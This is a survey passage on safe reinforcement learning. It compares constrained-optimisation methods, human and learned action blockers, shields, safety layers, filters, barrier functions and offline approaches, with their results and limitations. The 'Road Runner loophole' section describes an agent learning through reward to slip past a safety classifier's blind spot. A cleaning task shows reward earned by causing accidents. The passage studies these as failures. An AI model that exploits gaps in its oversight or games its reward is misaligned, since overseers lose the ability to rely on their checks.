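An agent that starts without knowledge of danger learns which events are unsafe by experiencing them. Ray and colleagues point out that methods such as PPO and TRPO make this worse because they discard old experience, so agents must keep encountering unsafe events to keep learning about them. They thought methods with a replay memory or a learned world model were more promising.

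Even if an agent had always kept its average within Safety Gym's limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, it could have taken 250,000 unsafe steps in a run of 10 million. In Doggo's longer runs, it could have taken 2.5 million.

Final scores hide most of this. Tomilin and colleagues therefore measured the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit:

violation = average of max(cost − d, 0) over training / d

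Suppose an agent has a cost of 75 per episode for the first third of training and 20 after that. Its final cost is under the limit of 25, but its overshoot is (50 × 1/3) / 25, or about 0.67.

They calculated this for four constrained methods on the easiest version of each task. In one task, a humanoid had to run without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. One of the three was P3O, which increases its penalty while the policy is over the limit. On this task, its average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself, which was 25. P3O was also one of the two strongest methods by final results. Across all tasks and levels, it had the highest reward among the safe policies in eight of 24 cases, more than any other method.

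PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of cases but had the highest reward among the safe policies in only two. A researcher ranking the methods by final reward would choose P3O, while someone training a real robot might prefer PPO-Lagrangian.

These measurements come from ten training runs per task, each 500 million steps long. The CRAX software made this practical by simulating thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. The researchers estimate that the full set of experiments took two weeks and would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym. They found that with only three runs, the number used in the 2019 comparison, the margin of error on a single task was typically about 40% of the score. The Safety Gym averages are more reliable than single-task scores because each combines 54 runs over 18 tasks.

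An agent can train freely in a simulator first and under a limit later. Tomilin and colleagues tried this on the hardest versions of four tasks. It helped a two-legged robot stepping around hazards, because training under the limit from the start had made it too cautious. But with a robot arm reaching for targets, three of the four constrained methods still exceeded the limit at the end of training. This suggests that unsafe habits from the first stage can be hard to remove.

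Learning safe control from camera images is harder still, and remains largely unsolved on these tasks. When 64-by-64-pixel images replaced the usual sensor readings, even unconstrained PPO learned nothing useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.

### A limit of zero

A robot can meet a limit on average cost and still have occasional disastrous episodes. For example, if an episode spent entirely inside a dangerous area costs 1,000, a robot that has one such episode in 40 and no unsafe steps in the other 39 averages 25 per episode. Some researchers use stricter constraints, such as a limit on the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. For this robot, that average would be 500, because half of those episodes cost 1,000 and the other half cost nothing.

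In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that an average limit suits gradual costs, such as wear or battery use, but that no catastrophic failure is acceptable, so they set the limit to zero. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that violations essentially never happen.

Existing methods work poorly under this limit. A Lagrangian penalty can only rise, since the cost can never be below zero, so a single period of bad behaviour can make the agent permanently overcautious. CPO spends much of its time on updates that reduce cost and ignore reward. Suppose a robot has to enter a workshop to do its job, but sometimes knocks things over there. The quickest way to reduce the cost may be to stop entering the workshop. The robot then has no cost left to reduce and little chance to discover that it could work inside by moving carefully.

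SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. Wagner and colleagues used 75%. The algorithm calculates one update that is best for cost and another that is best for reward, then blends them, giving the reward update as much weight as the requirement allows. For example, if the cost update would reduce the cost by 2 and the reward update would increase it by 1, the blend must reduce it by 1.5, which takes five parts of the cost update to one part of the reward update.

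They compared the method with ten others on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including its hardest navigation tasks, with every limit set to zero. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation, then the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs in a circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 7.5 |
| Car pushes a box | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 65%, −0.13 |
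| Point moves to goals | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 47%, 1.3 |
| Car moves to goals | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 45%, 1.2 |
| Hopper obeys a speed limit | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 510 |

CPO had exceeded the limit of 25 on most Safety Gym tasks. Here it was one of the safest methods, but it earned negative rewards on the harder tasks. SB-TRPO earned more on those tasks but had more unsafe episodes. In each of the two goal tasks, all 11 methods had a violation in at least 11% of episodes.

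Wagner and colleagues tested the policies' safety only at the end of training. They assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, and their method does not cover safe exploration. They suspect that the remaining failures come partly from problems common to all the methods, such as unsafe events that are too rare to learn from easily and noisy estimates from limited data. They recommend adding safeguards that operate while the policy is running in real use.

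## Blocking, undoing or avoiding dangerous trials

Some methods check each action individually, so they can in principle prevent even the first accident, whereas a limit on average cost cannot stop a particular bad action. This requires knowledge of a danger before the agent has experienced it, and the methods differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from.

### A person with a veto

The safety driver in Wayve's Twizy took over when the car began to go wrong. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) turned this kind of supervision into a general procedure. At each step the program proposes an action in a game, and a person watching the screen decides whether it would cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome unacceptable even at the start of training. If so, the person substitutes a safe action and the program receives a penalty.

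The software records every decision. After a few hours, a convolutional network called the Blocker learns from these records to predict which actions the person would block, and then takes over permanently. The researchers set it to block in doubtful cases, because missing one dangerous action is worse than stopping a few harmless ones.

Lost lives in Atari games harm nobody, so the researchers had to invent catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, which usually happens when the Coyote catches the player. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the person watching does not need to be good at the game. Two of the researchers watched each game for about four and a half hours at reduced speed. The Blocker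 then supervised 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

Without supervision, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

For comparison, the researchers trained programs that received the penalty but were not blocked after the human phase ended. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything a program could win in an episode, yet the program never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone, because of the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. Even after a program had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers stopped the learning and had the program always take its most probable action, it made no further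 attempts. Keeping the Blocker in place makes this forgetting harmless if the Blocker detects every attempt.

### The Road Runner loophole

An early version of the Blocker for Road Runner failed after 16 million frames. In this game, a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where a half-trained program scores more than it would on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the program eventually learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker did not detect the danger in that position, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without supervision.

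Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The program had learned to get past the Blocker through trial and error, without aiming to fool it, because the reward reinforced the deaths that the Blocker failed to prevent. A classifier that makes very few mistakes on ordinary play can therefore fail badly when those mistakes earn reward, much as KataGo lost to programs trained to find its weaknesses.

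The researchers also estimated how much human labour the method needs:

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of watching, at 0.8 seconds per observation and about one attempt per 166 observations from the untrained program. After the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

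Rare or distant dangers also require a lot of human time. If falling off a ledge in Montezuma's Revenge counted as a catastrophe, someone might have to watch 100 million frames before the program had reached every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more, and concluded that their version of the method would not scale to such games.

### Calculating which actions are safe

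A computer can do the blocking if it has a model of how the world responds to actions. For example, a cart might be able to raise or lower its speed by one square per step, or keep it the same, before each move. It is travelling at two squares per step, with five free squares between it and a wall. If it speeds up, it moves three squares and has two left. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash, because even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves two more squares and then another one, into the wall.

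A shield is a program that blocks such actions. To build one, the software lists every state in which no accident has happened, then removes any state from which no action is sure to lead to a state still on the list. It repeats this until nothing changes. The agent can stay safe indefinitely from any state that remains, and the shield allows only actions that keep it among those states. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), using simplified models with a finite number of states, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those models are.

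For Atari games, nobody has such a model. The console has 128 bytes of memory, which allows 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations of values, and the rules are embedded in the game's code. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, 2021) used the emulator to look ahead.

They first checked how safe trained agents already were. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and tested seven agents, trained with five algorithms, including DQN. They ran each test from 30 slightly different starting situations. Since the game and the agent had no further randomness, these 30 runs covered everything that could happen in this set-up. An agent satisfied a property only if it held in all 30 runs.

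The agents passed 72 of the 301 tests. There were 24 properties that all seven agents violated and only four that all seven satisfied. Higher-scoring agents were generally safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but a high score did not guarantee even simple precautions. In Assault, firing too often overheats the gun and costs a life. An on-screen bar shows the temperature, and the player only has to stop firing to prevent overheating, yet every agent overheated the gun in at least one run.

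The researchers acknowledge that their choice of properties was subjective. One property classed any failure to score a strike in Bowling as unsafe. The figure of 24 therefore partly reflects a demand for near-perfect play, but the Assault result is harder to excuse.

Their shield tries sequences of actions in the emulator before each move. It allows only actions that have a safe continuation for the next few steps, and plays the one the agent rates highest. Looking five steps ahead, it made DQN and a newer agent, IQN, satisfy every property whose violations a player can avoid by acting in the ten frames before they would occur. Neither agent needed retraining.

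Looking a few steps ahead does not help with dangers that take longer to develop. A shield that looked only two steps ahead would have let the cart speed up. In Bowling, hundreds of frames pass between a bad throw and the ball missing the pins. With 18 actions, there are about 1.9 million possible five-step sequences, and each extra step multiplies that number by 18, although the shield seldom has to check them all. DQN failed 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield. The method also needs a copy of the world that software can run forward and rewind, which an emulator provides but a factory does not.

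### A small correction to each action

A robot's actions are continuous, so software cannot check them all one by one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a final step to the policy that changes a proposed action just enough to keep a measured quantity within its limit. They called it a safety layer. It relies on a simple prediction:

next value ≈ current value + g(s) × action

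where a small neural network calculates g(s), the sensitivity of the quantity to the action in state s. Suppose a cooling plant is at 24 °C, its limit is 25 °C, and g is 2. If the policy proposes an action of 0.8, the predicted temperature is 25.6 °C. The safety layer lowers the action to 0.5, which gives a prediction of exactly 25 °C. It leaves any action with a prediction under the limit unchanged.

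The researchers tested this with DDPG in four simulated tasks: steering a ball inside a line segment or a cube, and flying a spaceship through a corridor or an arena. In ten training runs per task, agents with the safety layer never crossed a boundary in the evaluation episodes after each training episode. Agents penalized near the boundaries crossed them often. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls, which ended their episodes.

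The prediction network also had to learn from experience. For each task, Dalal and colleagues first recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, ending an episode if the agent broke a limit. The count of zero violations excludes those that occurred during these recordings. The researchers compare this setup to an industrial plant where a cautious backup controller takes over near the limit, so the recordings contain no real accidents. But the plant needs a reliable backup controller before learning begins.

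Random actions were also better data than steadier ones. When the agent repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Varied data had helped QT-Opt too.

The safety layer suits quantities that change smoothly and respond quickly to correction. It cannot help if the agent is already too close to the wall to stop, so the researchers made the layer intervene some distance before the real boundary. Their formula also assumes only one limit matters at a time.

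### From camera images to a proof

Hunt and colleagues combined a learned object detector with rules that a theorem prover had checked. They trained the detector on artificial scenes made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background, so it needed no practice in the task. During the policy's training, the software used the detected positions to check each proposed action and replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. The policy still received the whole image.

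For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the rule is a stopping-distance calculation. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared or brake at 2, and makes one decision per second. If it accelerates, it covers 2.5 metres in the next second and reaches 3 metres per second. It then needs 2.25 metres to stop. With an allowance of 0.5 metres for detection errors, the software permits acceleration only if the measured gap is more than 5.25 metres.

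The table compares PPO alone with PPO under these checks. The figures are medians of at least four training runs.

| Simulated task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with checks | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some objects and avoid others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another vehicle | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
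| Clean up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The cleaning task is deliberately designed so that an agent could earn more reward by causing accidents. Hitting an obstacle scatters new mess, and the agent is rewarded for picking it up. The checks prevent this exploit without changing the reward.

Hunt and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe if four conditions hold: the detector's error never exceeds the allowance, training starts in a safe state with a safe action always available, the equations of motion cover everything that can actually happen, and the description of the agent's controls is correct. They consider these conditions mild, which is reasonable for simple graphics and known obstacles. But a detector in a busy street has no guaranteed maximum error and can miss a person altogether.

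### Does a filter make the agent worse?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that blocking actions need not hold the agent back in the long run. A safety filter is any program that checks and replaces actions, so the term covers the methods above. The proof is for a perfect filter, which never lets the agent leave the set of states from which it can stay safe, and never changes an action that would keep the agent in that set.

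With such a filter, the agent can still take every safe action but no unsafe one, so the best return it can earn equals that of the best policy that is always safe. An ordinary learning algorithm can approach that return without any built-in handling of safety, if it would normally find the best policy in an environment of this kind.

The proof also requires that every episode starts in a safe state, that the environment and rewards do not change over time, that rewards have a maximum size, and that the filter stays on after training. An overcautious filter breaks the second condition. A filter that held the cart to one square per step everywhere would prevent crashes, but the cart would never learn to go faster on a long clear stretch. The comparison is with the best safe policy, so a robot that is free to drive through vases may earn more.

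Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with a simulated car from Safety-Gymnasium. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of cautious driving, and allowed the action if the car could stop without an accident. It permitted no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with CPO or an unfiltered learner. With either filter, the car's final return was at least as high as with CPO or the unfiltered learner.

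The filters relied on a cautious driving policy that itself needed 2 million steps of training in the simulator, while the comparisons used 100,000 steps for one task and 150,000 for the other. The violation counts cover only these shorter runs. The successful filter also relied on a stationary car being safe among fixed obstacles, whereas stopping could be dangerous for a two-legged robot in mid-stride or a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

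### Learning the boundary while exploring

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without the prepared filter. The designer specifies which states are unsafe, and the software learns a barrier function from the agent's own experience. This function assigns a number to every state. The number is at most η at the start and at least ν in any unsafe state, and its average rise per step is at most c. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

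(η + cT) / ν

With η = 1, ν = 100, c = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the bound is (1 + 10)/100, or 11%. The method estimates the average rise by comparing each situation with similar ones in the agent's records, using what statisticians call a kernel.

The table gives results for all seven simulated tasks. The last column counts unsafe steps when the researchers tested the finished policy.

| Task | Training steps | Violations in training | Guaranteed probability of staying safe | Average cost per test episode |
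|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 | 18.2 |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 | 0 |
| Swinging pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 | 7.8 |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 | 0 |
| Ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 | 0 |

Five of the finished policies had no violations in the tests, but the ant was in an unsafe state for more than one training step in six. This is partly because the published algorithm corrects an action only when the agent is already in an unsafe state, by looking for a similar action that should lead back out. For the ant, "unsafe" means that its body is less than 25 centimetres above the ground, which may do no damage, but a correction made only after reaching an unsafe state would be too late if a pedestrian were in the way.

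Majumdar and colleagues do not report training violations for the Lagrangian methods they compared theirs with, so the counts do not show whether their method made training safer. In a separate experiment, relaxing the rule by lowering the hopper's required height from 80 to 70 centimetres reduced the violations from 3,745 to none.

### Keeping a way back

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel took a different approach, defining exploration as safe if the agent always keeps a high enough probability of getting back to where it started. The walker may follow the unknown path as long as she can still turn back, but she may not jump down to a ledge she cannot climb back from.

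This definition does not require a list of hazards, since neither a broken robot nor a stuck one can return. But the agent needs some prior belief about how the world works to judge whether it could return from a place it has never visited. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that finding the best exploration plan under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore used a faster method that stays within the rule but may explore less than it could. One of their tests simulated the exploration of Martian terrain, where nobody can rescue a stuck rover.

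In *Leave no Trace*, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to restore the starting situation. If the reset policy's value estimate indicates that the agent would have trouble getting back after the next action, the software abandons the attempt and runs the reset policy immediately. Several networks make the estimate, and disagreement between them indicates an unfamiliar situation. In simulated tasks, the method greatly reduced manual resets, and agents entered fewer states that they could not leave. But the reset policy starts out untrained and learns partly from occasions when the agent gets stuck, and someone then has to reset the agent by hand.

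Ray and colleagues' objection applies here because some useful actions, such as a surgeon's incision, cannot be undone. A reset can also count as a success even though the agent has caused harm, as when a car runs a red light, frightens a cyclist and drives back to its starting point. Including the cyclist's fright in the state description might solve this problem, but someone would have to anticipate that kind of harm.

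### Learning from records and in safer places

An agent can avoid dangerous trials altogether by learning only from recordings, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Unlike imitation, it uses rewards, so it can combine the good parts of several mediocre attempts into a policy better than any of them.

The main difficulty in offline learning is estimating the value of actions that the recordings lack. Suppose drivers always brake in a certain situation, and the network correctly values braking at 5. With no examples of accelerating there, the network may overestimate the value of accelerating at 8. The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate, so the error spreads to earlier situations. An offline learner can't discover the mistake by trying to accelerate, as an agent that could practise would. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower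 the estimates for unfamiliar ones.

QT-Opt's network learned to grasp mostly from recordings, but those recordings came from real trial and error, and the network improved with further practice. A policy trained only on recordings isn't tested until it first runs on a real machine.

In *Learning to be Safe*, Krishnan Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) first let the agent fail in a setting where failure is acceptable. There they train a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. Like other value estimates, these are passed back from failures to earlier actions. If the next action has an estimated failure probability of 0.4 and the discount is 0.9, the current action's estimate is 0.36, so the critic can identify the risk before a failure occurs. In a new task, the agent chooses only among actions whose estimate is below a set threshold.

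They tested this on simulated navigation, a walking quadruped and a hand turning an object. While learning the new tasks, their agents had substantially fewer failures, such as falls and drops, than agents trained with standard methods or earlier safe ones. They also learned faster and more steadily. Failures still happened in the first stage. The method also depends on the two settings having similar dangers, since a critic trained on a flat floor has no training data about stairs.

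### Where the knowledge of danger comes from

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Source in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Human blocking, then a classifier | A supervisor and labelled catastrophes | Four and a half hours of watching per game |
| Look-ahead shield | Safety properties and an exact model | The Atari emulator |
| Safety layer | Limits and data on how actions affect them | 1,000 random episodes per task |
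| Checks on camera images | Equations of motion and an object detector | Verified models and artificial images |
| Safety filter with simulated driving | A cautious policy and a known safe stop | 2 million simulated steps |
| Kernel-based barrier | A definition of unsafe states | The designers, then violations in training |
| Learned reset | A test for a successful reset, and help when stuck | The simulator |
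| Offline learning | Recordings that cover the important actions | Earlier trials by people or machines |
| Safety critic | Failures in a similar setting | An earlier training task |

The methods with no violations started with the most knowledge. The kernel-based method started with little more than a definition of unsafe states, and its agents learned the rest by entering those states. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but the pattern fits how the methods work. Several of the zero counts also exclude mistakes made in an earlier simulator stage, where they did no harm.

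Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent might need fewer examples of harm if it learned a model of the world in safe places and used it to predict dangers it has never encountered, much as chemists avoid certain substances although nobody has ever been exposed to them. Chemists can do this because their theories hold for substances they have not handled. But a neural network trained only in safe places would have to make its most important predictions about situations unlike any in its data, and the agent could not check them without taking the risk.
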